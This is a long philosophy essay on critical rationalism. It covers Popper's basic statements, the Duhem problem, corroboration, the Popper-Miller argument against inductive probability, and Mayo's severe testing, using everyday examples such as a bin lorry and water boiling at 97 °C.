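Agassi says that by 1935 Popper had an answer to how great the risk of failure must be before a scientific discussion counts as effective criticism. The risk depends on how likely it is that scientists can design and perform an experiment that refutes the theory, and they can estimate this by common sense or by using a rival theory. In 1945 Popper allowed weaker kinds of criticism in history, philosophy and ethics, but Agassi finds no comparable answer for these. Historians and moral philosophers can still ask whether a participant would give up his framework if a rival one solved the problem better. By Agassi's account, the scholastics had ruled out giving up their framework before their discussions began.

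## Deciding where a criticism may stop

When the neighbour objects that today is a public holiday, Anna can ask how he knows. He says he saw it on his kitchen calendar. She can ask whether the calendar is this year's and, once he has shown her the cover, whether the printer put the holidays on the right days. She is now criticising his criticism, as any critical rationalist would allow, and this may go on for as long as it did when he was asking her for reasons.

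### The regress of criticizers

Sepetyi (2020), in *Non-justificationism and the negativist legend about Karl Popper's philosophy*, calls this problem the infinite regress of criticizers. A criticizer is a statement that someone uses to criticise another. Sepetyi raised the problem against the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who holds that it is reasonable to adopt the theory that best survives critical scrutiny. In steps, the argument is this:

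1. It is reasonable to adopt a statement only if it has survived criticism better than its rivals.
2. Nobody can criticise a statement without using other statements as criticizers.
3. These cannot be just any statements. Every theory conflicts with some statement or other, so if all statements were equally good criticizers, no theory would do better than any other.
4. A critic must therefore use criticizers that it is reasonable to adopt, and by step 1 those must already have survived criticism.
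5. Criticising them takes further criticizers, which must also have survived criticism, and so on without end.
6. So no criticism can ever begin, and it is not reasonable to adopt anything.

Sepetyi says that this mirrors the original regress. The resemblance comes from step 4, which requires a criticizer to have survived criticism before it can count against anything, just as the original argument required a reason to be justified before it could support anything. A critical rationalist who does not accept Musgrave's principle can ask for less and let a critic use any statement that nobody currently objects to. An unexamined statement meets this condition, so criticism can begin immediately.

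But the weaker condition admits too much. If Anna answers that there are no public holidays this month, nobody has examined her statement either. Her statement conflicts with the neighbour's, and logic shows only that the two cannot both be right. The same is true of a theory and an observation report that contradicts it, since someone could give up the report and keep the theory. Sepetyi quotes the philosopher Mark Notturno, who points out that a valid argument can make people choose between alternatives, but they still have to make the choice themselves. The critic escapes the infinite series but still has to know which of two conflicting statements to give up and how long to go on checking the one she keeps.

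### Popper's basic statements

Popper dealt with both problems in chapter 5 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (sections 25 to 30), where he calls the reports that scientists use to test theories "basic statements". A basic statement reports that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for example that there is a raven in a certain region. No law entails such a statement by itself. "All ravens are black", for example, does not imply that any ravens exist. But a basic statement can contradict a law, as a report of a white raven would. Popper leaves "observable" undefined, but says he could equally well speak of the positions and movements of visible bodies, such as a pointer on a dial. This keeps the observer's experiences out of the definition of a basic statement.

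Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, at first wanted testing to end at "protocol sentences", which recorded immediate experience and needed no confirmation. Otto Neurath, another member, gave an example of a protocol sentence in which Otto records at 3.17 that at 3.16 he said to himself that at 3.15 he had observed a table in the room. Unlike Carnap, Neurath allowed scientists to delete a protocol sentence that conflicted with their theories. Popper welcomed this but complained that Neurath had given no rules for deleting, so anyone could save any theory by deleting inconvenient sentences.

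Popper also denied that reports of experience are safer than other statements. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone can experience, because "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in regular ways, and no single experience covers all of that behaviour. Retreating to "I see that this table is white" does not help, because a statement about the speaker is harder for others to test than one about the table.

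In Popper's view, testing has no natural end, because anyone can use some theory to deduce further basic statements from a basic statement and test those too. Scientists have to stop somewhere if they want a result, and they stop at statements so easy to test that investigators are likely to agree about them. If they disagree, they carry on testing. Popper compares this to a proof, which a mathematician breaks into steps small enough for any trained person to check. Someone who still doubts the proof must point to a faulty step. Likewise, someone who rejects an experimental result must put forward a statement that contradicts it and explain how to test it, not just report his doubts. By this standard, Anna has not yet criticised the calendar by asking about the printer, but she would if she said that another calendar gives a different date.

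Popper replies to each part of Fries's trilemma. A scientist who stops at a basic statement accepts it as a kind of dogma, but only in the sense that he has stopped arguing for it, and he can start testing again whenever he needs to. The series of possible tests is infinite, but nobody is trying to prove anything by completing it. As for psychologism, experience causes scientists to accept basic statements, but Popper denies that it justifies them, any more than "thumping the table" would. He compares science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they think the piles will hold for the time being, even though they have not reached solid ground.

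Bartley extended this answer beyond observation. In a passage that Sepetyi quotes, he says that everyone holds countless unexamined assumptions, and that anyone who criticises one belief must take many others for granted, including those she uses to criticise it. She may use these because they are "unproblematical at present". She stops when she reaches positions she can find no criticism of, and resumes if someone later finds one. Bartley's version applies to ethics and metaphysics, where there may be nothing to observe, but it gives less guidance than Popper's, which requires scientists to stop at something an outsider could easily check. People who share a prejudice find it unproblematic, and may do so for centuries.

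### Water that boils at 97 °C

Suppose that a student tests the law that pure water boils at 100 °C at standard pressure, which is 101.3 kilopascals (kPa), roughly the average at sea level. (The modern value is 99.97 °C, so the law is correct only to the nearest degree.) She brings some distilled water to the boil, and her thermometer shows 97 °C. The law, L, entails a reading of 100 °C only together with four assumptions:

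- A₁: The water is pure.
- A₂: It is boiling.
- A₃: The pressure is 101.3 kPa.
- A₄: The thermometer is accurate at this temperature.

If P is the prediction that the thermometer will show 100 °C, her reasoning has this form:

(L & A₁ & A₂ & A₃ & A₄) → P  
not-P  
Therefore, not-(L & A₁ & A₂ & A₃ & A₄)

Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the reading excludes only the one in which all five are true. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, drew attention to this difficulty in 1906, arguing that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation.

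The student borrows a second thermometer, which also shows 97 °C. If only the first were faulty, the two should disagree. She puts both in melting ice, where they correctly show 0 °C. They could still be wrong near the top of the scale, but the traditional check is to put them in boiling water, which relies on the law she is testing. She then finds a barometer, which shows about 91 kPa, a normal pressure some 900 metres above sea level, so her assumption about the pressure was false. The law doesn't apply to water at 91 kPa, so her readings don't refute it. In this range the boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 3.5 kPa drop in pressure, so water should boil in her laboratory at about 97 °C, as both thermometers show.

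The reading of 97 °C did not contradict the law on its own. The basic statement that would have contradicted it is that pure water is boiling here at 101.3 kPa and 97 °C. The student accepted the temperature but, after looking at the barometer, rejected the pressure. Even if she had accepted both, Popper would have wanted more than one reading. In the passages reprinted as *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper 1959), he says that scientists should regard a theory as falsified only if they discover a reproducible effect that refutes it, and that a few stray reports are not enough.

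She could go on to test the barometer against another one. She stops because nobody disputes the reading, and anybody who wants to can check it. But her decision to look at the pressure in the first place did not follow from logic. Duhem thought that physicists rely on good sense for such decisions, and Sepetyi similarly says that people weigh how plausible each premise is and what else they would lose by giving it up. Popper says little about this. In a note, he remarks that Duhem denied that crucial experiments are possible because he thought of them as verifying a theory, whereas Popper claims only that they can falsify one. This addresses Duhem's argument that physicists do not prove a theory by refuting its rival, but not his argument that a refutation does not show which premise is false.

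Popper was more concerned with people who never look for the false premise at all. Instead of finding a barometer, the student might have said that some unknown influence in the room lowered the boiling point that morning. Popper lists four ways to rescue a theory like this: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, questioning the experimenter's reliability, or questioning the acumen of a theorist who cannot reconcile the theory with the result. Changing a definition would work well here. The philosopher Hans Cornelius held that the melting point of lead was part of the definition of lead, so something otherwise like lead but with a different melting point would not be lead. The student could say the same about water and its boiling point. For a long time the Celsius scale defined 100 °C as the boiling point of water at standard pressure, and under that definition no measurement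 could have contradicted the law.

Popper admits that no logical argument can defeat people who rescue theories in these ways, so he proposes a rule against it. Scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. The hypothesis of low pressure meets this condition because it implies that a barometer will show less than 101.3 kPa and that the same water will boil at 100 °C in a vessel kept at standard pressure. Together with the relation between pressure and boiling point, it also implies that water will boil at about 95 °C at an altitude of 1,500 metres, where the pressure is about 84.5 kPa. The hypothesis of an unknown influence has no further consequences to test. Popper makes an exception for the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake, so the student could have ignored a single odd reading that did not recur.

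It can be hard to tell whether a hypothesis breaks the rule. Popper's example of a bad one was FitzGerald and Lorentz's suggestion that bodies contract as they move through the ether, which explained why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Popper said the suggestion had no testable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it had some, and Popper conceded the mistake but added that the hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity.

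A scientist can also obey the rule and blame the wrong premise. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also deviated, but nobody found the proposed planet, Vulcan, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. Both rescues were legitimate because astronomers could look for the planets and might have failed to find them.

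Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, argues that Popper's account of basic statements is implicitly conventionalist and should have driven him towards the holism of W. V. Quine, who held that people can keep any statement if they change enough others. Popper did say that basic statements are conventions in the sense that scientists accept them by agreement. But he thought conventionalists choose laws by agreement, whereas his scientists agree about particular events and judge laws by them. The student's behaviour partly supports Thornton. She checked the pressure because a well-established law was in trouble, and she would probably not have bothered if the thermometer had shown 100 °C. The law influenced which statements she tested, but it did not affect what the barometer showed, and a reading of 101.3 kPa would have left her with a much more serious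 problem.

### Whether the decision is arbitrary

Popper may not be able to use this point about the barometer. The student accepted the statement that it shows 91 kPa because she saw the needle there, and according to Popper, seeing it caused her decision but did not justify it. The British philosopher Susan Haack objected in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) that this makes the decision arbitrary. If what a scientist sees has no bearing on whether she ought to accept a basic statement, she might as well toss a coin, and any refutation that depends on her decision will be arbitrary too.

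Popper compares the decision to a jury's verdict. The verdict gives no grounds for what it asserts, but the jury must follow rules of procedure, and a court can quash the verdict if the jury broke them. The judge can also use the verdict as a premise in a reasoned judgment. So a decision without justification need not be a whim. But courts have these rules for a reason. They call witnesses who were at the scene because they are more likely to know what happened. If we explain in the same way why scientists look at barometers, we have to say that people who look are more likely to be right, which is close to what Haack wants Popper to admit.

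Further tests alone do not remove the difficulty, because each ends in another basic statement that someone accepts after seeing something. Agreement does not remove it either, since a group can also decide arbitrarily.

A better reply is that critics can test the practice of relying on observers, and the practice could fail the test. Several people can read the barometer without hearing one another's answers while somebody else varies the pressure. If their reports depended on their moods, they would disagree. Popper mentions that scientists may need to test the reaction times of the experts who carry out their tests. Coin-tossing would fail at once, since two tosses about the same needle would conflict half the time. Critical rationalists can therefore reject coin-tossing without first establishing that eyesight is reliable. They use eyesight in the test but risk finding out that it is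 unreliable, just as Miller's physicist could refute the law of expansion with a thermometer that relied on that law.

This reply does not help against observers who make the same errors, and it requires a concession from Popper. The student can find out about the barometer by looking at it only because what she sees normally depends on where the needle is. Popper allows that accepting a basic statement may be, psychologically, a "well-adapted reaction", but he thinks that epistemologists can ignore this. They cannot ignore it if they want to explain why scientists should look rather than toss coins. His word "decision" also obscures this dependence. As Sepetyi points out, people can decide how to act, but they cannot believe something by deciding to. A critical rationalist can concede all this and still deny that the student's statement is made probable by her seeing the needle. But a reliabilist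 would call the same dependence justification, and it is becoming hard to say what the two disagree about.

### What a stopping point is worth

Modest foundationalists, who also treat their stopping points as fallible, may well ask what the difference is when Miller calls observation "fundamental" to science but not "foundational". Sepetyi admits that the assumptions at which critical rationalists stop play a role similar to the "immediate knowledge" of earlier philosophers, which was supposed to need no further argument. A modest foundationalist could accept this, and could also accept what he adds, that critical rationalists regard these assumptions as fallible, cannot list them all, and see no sharp line between them and inferred claims.

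Notturno says that critical thinkers eventually reach statements that they believe only because these seem true to them, and he thinks it more accurate to say so than to call the statements justified. According to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, seeming true is what justifies them until there are grounds for doubt. The two philosophers describe the same situation but disagree about whether a belief held in this way can support other beliefs. For Huemer, the student's belief about the barometer can give some support to what she infers from it, whereas for Popper she can use it only to test her other beliefs.

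Michael Williams comes closer to Popper because he does not appeal to appearances. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), he says he thinks sceptics take for granted a view of justification on which people must have grounds for a belief before they have a right to it. On his own "default and challenge" model, people have this right from the start, as a defendant is presumed innocent, and lose it if they cannot answer a proper challenge. A challenger needs a reason, such as evidence that the belief is false or that the person formed it in an unreliable way. Anna's neighbour gave no such reason when he kept asking how she knew.

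Popper asks nearly the same of a doubter, who must state a contrary claim and explain how to test it. Popper and Williams would usually stop at the same statements and reopen the discussion on the same occasions. But Williams, like the foundationalists, thinks a claim can be justified without the support of another claim, whereas Popper and Bartley deny that it needs justification. Williams can therefore count an unchallenged belief as justified, and as knowledge if it is true. Popper does not count the lack of a challenge in a belief's favour, which seems wise where everybody shares a prejudice or is afraid to speak. Williams can reply that evidence against a belief may defeat it even when nobody mentions the evidence.

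Ludwig Wittgenstein's view in *On Certainty*, which his editors compiled from his notes of 1949 to 1951, is further from Popper's. He compared some propositions to the hinges on which a door turns, because people can question other things only if they do not doubt these propositions. The student tests her thermometers, but she does not test whether they existed yesterday. One of Wittgenstein's own examples is that water boils over a fire and does not freeze. If people turned out to be wrong about this, he asks, what could they still rely on? Popper's scientists stop at the statements that are easiest to test, whereas nobody tests Wittgenstein's hinges, often because the test would rely on something less certain. Nobody decides to accept the hinges either, and he thought that giving reasons ends in a way of acting.

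Bartley agreed that a critic always takes a great deal for granted, but he denied that any particular proposition must be permanently exempt from criticism. Another of Wittgenstein's examples supports Bartley. Wittgenstein considered it certain that nobody had been on the Moon, and said that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe otherwise. Astronauts landed there in 1969. The landing shows that people can come to reject something that once seemed beyond testing. It does not refute Wittgenstein, who allowed that what people take for granted can shift, like the bed of a river. It is much harder to see what could count against the proposition that the Earth existed a hundred years ago. In such a case, Bartley can do little more than promise to listen if anyone thinks of an objection.

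In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Crispin Wright argues that someone is entitled to trust a presupposition of her inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The student may trust her eyesight on these terms, since an optician who tested it would have to rely on someone's senses. The regress, which was an objection to justification, in effect becomes part of the case for entitlement. Carrie Jenkins objected that Wright may have shown only that trust is sensible for people who want to inquire, not that they have any reason to think the presupposition true. A critical rationalist could accept this, because he uses the presupposition without claiming a right to believe it. Wright cannot, because he thinks that ordinary beliefs are justified only if people also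 have a warrant for what those beliefs presuppose.

The disagreement matters in practice when two statements conflict and nothing else counts against either. Suppose the student's barometer shows 91 kPa and the nearest weather station, at the same altitude, reports 101 kPa. Popper would tell her to test further, and she might discover that weather stations usually adjust their figures to sea level, so the two statements were compatible after all. If she had to act before finding this out, a modest foundationalist could advise her to go by the statement with more support. Popper does not rank basic statements this way, and his account of them gives her no way to choose until she can test again.

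## Judging what it means to have survived a test

Suppose the neighbour tells Anna that the council lorry now comes every Friday as well as every Tuesday. She has heard nothing about the change, but she can look out of the window on Friday morning. If no lorry comes, he is wrong. If one comes, his claim has survived a test that it could easily have failed, and most people would say that she now has some reason to believe it. Popper, Albert and Bartley cannot agree without letting positive justification back in. But they treat a claim that has survived criticism differently from one that nobody has examined, and they have to explain the difference.

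### Corroboration and severity

Popper called a theory's record of surviving severe tests its corroboration. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2006) explains that, roughly, a theory passes a severe test in Popper's sense when it entails the result and its existing rivals either do not predict that result or predict the opposite. Anna would not test the neighbour's claim severely by looking out on a Tuesday, because the lorry comes on Tuesdays anyway. A severe test would be to look out on a Friday, when the old timetable and the new claim disagree.

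Popper also tried to measure corroboration. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H|E) for its probability given the evidence E. One of his formulas for the degree to which E corroborates H is:

C(H, E) = [P(E|H) − P(E)] / [P(E|H) − P(H & E) + P(E)]

The value is −1 if E contradicts H, and 0 if E is irrelevant to it. The highest value H can reach is 1 − P(H), so tests can corroborate a bold hypothesis more than a cautious one. This is one reason Popper denied that corroboration is a kind of probability. "The lorry will come on Friday or it will not" has a probability of 1, but no test can corroborate it. Popper also held that the formula measures corroboration only when E reports "sincere efforts to overthrow" the hypothesis, and he thought nobody could formalise sincerity.

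If a test's severity depends on which rival theories exist, it also depends on history. In *Responses*, Alan Musgrave (2006) recalls an odd result of a view he once tentatively favoured. On that view, Einstein's theory gets no credit for predictions that Newton's theory had already made, so it would have been better supported if it had come directly after Aristotle's. John Worrall, another philosopher in Popper's tradition, prefers the rule that evidence supports a theory only if nobody used it to construct the theory. If the neighbour based his claim on seeing a lorry last Friday, that lorry does not count in the claim's favour, but what happens this Friday can.

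Popper denied that surviving even severe tests shows that a theory is true or probable, or that it will survive further tests. Miller says that a failure to falsify a conjecture provides "no shred of justification" for it. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), he challenges his opponents to name the objective advantage that a hypothesis gains from empirical support. He thinks it gains none, since tests can only demote a hypothesis.

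Popper was less consistent. He once suggested that a theory's degree of corroboration indicates how close to the truth it appears to be at the time. Miller calls this unfortunate, since every refuted theory scores −1, whether it was slightly or hopelessly wrong. Popper also said that we can sometimes justify preferring one theory to another because it is better corroborated. Miller allows only a negative version of this. If a report contradicts theory A but not theory C, it follows that nobody should prefer A to C with respect to truth. On Miller's view, Anna learns something about the neighbour's claim if the lorry stays away. If it comes, she learns only that the old timetable was wrong or incomplete.

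### If failing would count against a claim

Bayesians, who represent rational belief by probabilities and revise them in the light of evidence, have a short argument that this cannot be right. The probability of any hypothesis before a test is an average of its probabilities after the possible results, weighted by how likely the results are:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The probability of a hypothesis H before a test is an average of its probabilities after passing and after failing, weighted by how likely each result is. So if both results are possible and failing would lower the probability of H, passing must raise it.

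Let H be the claim that the lorry now comes every Friday, and E the report that it comes this Friday. Suppose Anna gives H a probability of 0.3. If H is true the lorry is certain to come, so P(E|H) = 1. If H is false it may still come, for instance to catch up on a missed round, and she puts the chance of that at 0.2. Then:

P(E) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44  
P(H|E) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

If no lorry comes, the probability of H falls to 0. If one comes, it rises from 0.30 to 0.68. The weighted average of these two results, 0.68 × 0.44 + 0 × 0.56, is still 0.30. The calculation even fits Popper's view of which tests are worth making. If lorries of some kind passed on nine Fridays out of ten anyway, P(E|not-H) would be 0.9, and seeing one would raise the probability of H only to 0.32.

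One objection is that H's probability was already zero. Popper argued that a universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe. If the average of the law's probabilities after passing and after failing a test is zero, both must be zero, so passing cannot raise its probability. The objection does not apply to the neighbour's claim, which covers a limited number of Fridays. It also implies that refuting a law does not lower its probability.

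Critical rationalists do better to refuse to assign a probability to H. The asymmetry between refutation and proof does not require one, since a missing lorry contradicts the claim whatever anyone expected. The equation then does not apply to them, but it still applies to anyone who would be less confident of H if the test failed, and that includes nearly everyone who looks out of the window to check.

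### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper and Miller tried a bolder reply in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (*Nature*, 1983). They accepted that evidence E can raise the probability of a hypothesis H, but argued that the increase is never inductive.

Their argument divides H into two parts, "H or E" and "H or not-E". Together these are equivalent to H, because if H were false, both parts could be true only if E and not-E were both true. At least one part is always true, so P(H) equals the sum of their probabilities minus 1, both before and after the test. The change in the probability of H is therefore the sum of the changes in the probabilities of its parts.

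The first part follows from E, so its probability rises to 1 once Anna has seen the lorry. The change in the second part takes three lines:

Before: P(H or not-E) = 1 − P(E & not-H) = 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H|E))  
After: P(H or not-E | E) = P(H|E) = 1 − (1 − P(H|E))  
Change: −(1 − P(H|E))(1 − P(E))

Neither bracket in the last line can be negative, so the change is never positive. In Anna's case it is −0.32 × 0.56, or about −0.18.

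| Claim | Before | After E | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.30 | 0.68 | +0.38 |
| H or E | 0.44 | 1.00 | +0.56 |
| H or not-E | 0.86 | 0.68 | −0.18 |

Anna can deduce "the lorry came, or it comes every Friday" from "the lorry came". Popper and Miller regarded the other part, "H or not-E", as everything in H that goes beyond E, because it is just what she would have to add to E to obtain H. Since the evidence always lowers the probability of this part or at best leaves it unchanged, they concluded that all probabilistic support is purely deductive.

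Nobody disputes the algebra, but critics have almost uniformly rejected calling "H or not-E" the part of H that goes beyond E, according to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*. The prediction that the lorry will come next Friday follows from H and goes beyond what Anna saw this Friday. But it does not follow from "H or E", which is true if a lorry came this Friday, whatever happens next Friday. Nor does it follow from "H or not-E", which is true if no lorry came this Friday. It follows only from the two together, so dividing H in this way leaves it out of both parts. Yet if each Friday has its own 0.2 chance of a lorry when H is false, seeing one this Friday raises the probability of one next Friday from 0.44 to about 0.75.

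Popper and Miller knew of such examples and replied that evidence raises the probability of a claim only if the two share some content. Here the shared content is "the lorry comes this Friday or next Friday", which follows from both the report and the prediction. Intellectual Mathematics objects that this changes the subject, since the critics had attacked Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence. The shared content does not explain the increase either. If Anna thought the two Fridays were unrelated, the report and the prediction would still share that content, but the probability of a lorry next Friday would stay at 0.44. It rises only because she thinks both Fridays may depend on the same timetable, and reasoning from one to the other on that basis is what most people mean by induction.

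Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacked the other half of the argument, the claim that support for "H or E" is purely deductive. He compared two sets of probabilities for the same kind of hypothesis and evidence. The second part loses 0.2 in both sets. The first part, "H or E", gains 0.3 in one set, so the evidence supports the hypothesis overall, but only 0.1 in the other, so the evidence counts against it. The deductive relations are the same in both sets and entailment has no degrees, so entailment alone cannot explain why one gain is three times the other. The size of the gain depends on how probable "H or E" was beforehand.

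Treating that gain as deductive support also has a strange consequence when H is false. If no lorry comes, Anna's observation refutes H but entails "H or not-E", whose probability rises from 0.86 to 1. She would have to say that the observation refuted the neighbour's claim and also gave it deductive support of 0.14.

Even if Popper and Miller were right about how to describe the increase, Anna's probability for H would still be 0.68. That could satisfy someone who wanted a reason to believe the neighbour, whether or not the reason counts as inductive.

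### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo thinks that Bayesians and critical rationalists make the same mistake, which is to assume that an inconclusive reason for a claim must give the claim a probability. She uses probability to describe the test instead. On her account, H passes a severe test with result x if:

1. x fits H, and
2. if H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that fits H less well.

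She says that when both conditions hold, x is good evidence for H and warrants inferring it. The second condition does not include P(H). If the neighbour's claim is false, there is a 0.8 chance that no lorry comes on a given Friday. If Anna watches on three Fridays, and what happens on one does not affect the others, the probability that a false claim fails at least once is 0.992.

A claim can be well tested in this sense without being highly probable. After three Fridays with a lorry, someone who began by giving H a probability of 0.3 should raise it to 0.98. Someone who began at 0.01, perhaps because the council has just cut its budget, should raise it only to 0.56, even though the test was equally severe for both.

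The reverse is also possible. Mayo imagines a student, Isaac, picked at random from a suburb where 95 per cent of students are ready for college. He gets a low mark, which 80 per cent of unprepared students get but only 20 per cent of prepared ones do. The probability that he is ready is still 0.83, although his mark is no evidence of it. Bayesians can answer that they don't count the mark as evidence of readiness either, because it lowered the probability from 0.95. So the example is an objection to equating good evidence with a high final probability, but not to measuring support by how much the evidence raises the probability.

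How severely a claim has been tested depends on the claim, the test and the result together. In one of Mayo's statistical examples, measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers will announce an effect only if they measure 2 or more, and they measure 1.5. This result warrants the claim that the effect is smaller than 4, because an effect of 4 would have produced a measurement above 1.5 about 99 per cent of the time, but it does not show that there is no effect. It is also poor evidence that the effect is smaller than 1, since an effect of 1 would have produced a measurement above 1.5 only about 31 per cent of the time. If they had measured 0.1, an effect of 1 would have produced a higher measurement about 82 per cent of the time.

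Mayo argues that, by this standard, critical rationalists recommend severe tests without being able to say which tests are severe. They ask only which theory has done best so far. The best-tested theory may hardly have been tested at all, if its rivals have done even worse or nobody has proposed any. A result that no existing rival predicts may still be what we should expect from a theory nobody has thought of yet.

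Musgrave replied that a theory which has survived no severe test has not survived criticism, so critical rationalists need not recommend it. He thought they could adopt Mayo's definition of severity. He reconciles this with critical rationalism by distinguishing a reason for believing something from a reason for the thing believed. The lorry's arrival may make it reasonable for Anna to believe the neighbour without showing that what he says is true or probable. Miller rejects this position, and it does concede one form of positive justification, since it holds that survival makes a claim worthy of belief. Musgrave thinks the concession is necessary. He quotes Volker Gadenne, another critical rationalist, who says that without any kind of justification, believing a proposition is as justified as believing its opposite, and that this is Pyrrhonian scepticism.

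Mayo's example of a sick patient shows how hard it is to keep the two kinds of reason apart. Patients who believe they can will their disease away may tolerate the treatment better, so a patient may have a good reason to believe this even if everyone who has tried to will a disease away has failed. Musgrave surely does not mean that kind of reason. But if surviving criticism is a better reason for belief than comfort is, the obvious explanation is that false claims are less likely to survive criticism.

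In the paper Mayo criticised, Musgrave had written that critical rationalists deny that their method is reliable. In his reply he withdrew this and said that they may use a method without first showing it to be reliable, as long as they give it up if someone shows that it is unreliable. He denied that Mayo had shown this, because she had not found that the theories that best survive criticism are more often false than true. Her complaint is that nothing in the method prevents such theories from being mostly false.

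Musgrave's best objection is that Mayo's severe tests support only narrow claims. The lorry's arrival on three Fridays is a severe test of the claim that there is currently a regular Friday round rather than occasional catch-up visits, but not of the claim that the round will last all year. If the council is trying out Friday collections for a month, the lorry will come on all three Fridays, so Anna's test could not have shown that the round was temporary. Scientific theories always have consequences that nobody has checked, and Mayo accepts that a whole theory does not count as severely tested while important parts of it remain untested. Musgrave concludes that she cannot tell anyone which large theories to accept. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, also examines whether Mayo's approach can cover high-level theories.

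Mayo does not claim to offer an argument for whole theories. She thinks scientists learn a great deal by asking which errors their tests would have missed, and in this case asking that would lead Anna to go back to the window in the fifth week. Popper could have given the same good advice. But Mayo's account of warrant then does not cover the decision to treat a theory as true of unexamined cases, much as Miller's account of criticism does not.

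### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations depend on the 0.2, the chance of a lorry if the neighbour is wrong. For a Bayesian, this is an average over every way he could be wrong, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who suspects a month's trial will choose a higher figure. At 0.6, seeing the lorry raises the probability of H from 0.30 to only 0.42. Eells, who interprets probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, accepts that the strength of the evidence may vary from person to person in this way. But then Anna can persuade the neighbour's critics to accept her 0.68 only if they share her starting figures.

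Mayo avoids the average by asking about one specified error at a time. If catch-up visits are the only alternative, Anna can look up how often the lorry came on Fridays under the old timetable. But if it came on one Friday in five, that rate applies to the coming Friday only if the council still deals with missed rounds in the same way. Mayo replies that people can test such assumptions too, and that a conclusion can be more reliable than the evidence behind it, just as an average can be more accurate than the individual measurements. However, researchers do not always know their error rates, and without them they cannot say how severe a test was. Rubin (2025) argues that when scientists depart from a plan they registered in advance, even to improve the study, they may raise the rate of false positives by an unknown amount.

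Miller also needs probabilities, because he proposes to measure how thoroughly evidence E has tested a hypothesis H by 1 − P(H or E). The measure applies only if E comes from severe tests and not from a casual collection of facts. For Anna's Friday it is 0.56. Dividing this by the highest value possible for H, 1 − P(H) = 0.7, gives 0.8. This ratio always equals P(not-E|not-H), the probability that the claim would have failed the test if it were false, which is the number in Mayo's second condition.

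Miller takes 0.8 to be the proportion of H's content that E already contains, which does not support the rest of H. For Mayo, it is how often this test would expose a false claim, so it can help to warrant a true one. Miller could treat her error rate as a further conjecture, open to criticism. Anna's warrant would then depend on an assumption that might be wrong, but Mayo claims no more than that. If Miller denies that 0.8 has anything to do with how often the test catches false claims, he needs another explanation of why Anna should look out of the window on a Friday and not on a Tuesday.

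## Deciding what to believe and what to act on

Suppose that the lorry came last Friday, as the neighbour had said it would, and that it is now Thursday evening. Anna has to decide whether to believe that the lorry comes every Friday and whether to put her bins out. She can put off the first decision indefinitely, but she has to make the second tonight. Popper, Musgrave and Miller agree that one collection does not show the neighbour's claim to be true or probable. They disagree about whether she can have any reason to believe him and whether she needs one.

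### Popper's critical reasons

Popper would have allowed her a limited kind of reason. In passages of *Realism and the Aim of Science* that Sepetyi quotes, he ruled out positive reasons for scientific theories, but thought that people can often give reasons for preferring one theory to another by pointing out that it has withstood criticism better so far. He called these critical reasons, and insisted that arguing that theory A is better than theory B is very different from arguing that A is true. For example, a physicist can argue that Newton's theory is better than Kepler's laws while believing both are false.

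Elsewhere Popper was less careful. In a 1981 lecture he wanted people to weigh their reasons for and against a theory, and he once wrote that surviving severe criticism may count as a good critical reason in favour of a guess. He also admitted that giving reasons for a preference is justification in the ordinary sense, though only relative to the present state of the discussion. Bartley sometimes talked this way too. *David Miller a racionalita bez „dobrých důvodů“?* (Havlík, 2018) cites a passage in which he wrote that there was "good reason" to suppose that an argument against his own position could fail. Miller regards such passages in Popper as lapses into justificationism.

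Popper's restriction to preferences makes sense for theories like Newton's, because nobody can list all their possible rivals. But as Sepetyi notes, when people know all the alternatives, any reason for preferring one of them is an equally good reason for believing it. Anna has only two alternatives to consider, since either there is a regular Friday round or there is not. If she has a reason to prefer the neighbour's claim to its denial with respect to truth, she has just as much reason to believe it. People act on claims like this far more often than on theories like Newton's.

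Even for scientific theories, a critical reason does not prove that one theory is nearer the truth than another. Sepetyi considers the inference from "A has withstood criticism better than B" to "A is nearer the truth than B". It is invalid because the critics may have missed A's worst mistakes. It can be repaired by adding the premise that it is reasonable to believe that the theory which has withstood criticism better is nearer the truth, but this changes the conclusion to "it is reasonable to believe that A is nearer the truth than B".

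### Musgrave on the act of believing

Musgrave built his version of critical rationalism on this change of conclusion. He holds that people can justify their believing something (a belief-act) but not what they believe (a belief-content). His principle is that it is reasonable to adopt the theory that best survives critical scrutiny. He sets a lower standard for beliefs that come from perception or from other people, which are reasonable unless they have failed to withstand criticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Volker Gadenne and John Watkins, who also brought back some form of justification while accepting Popper's criticism of induction.

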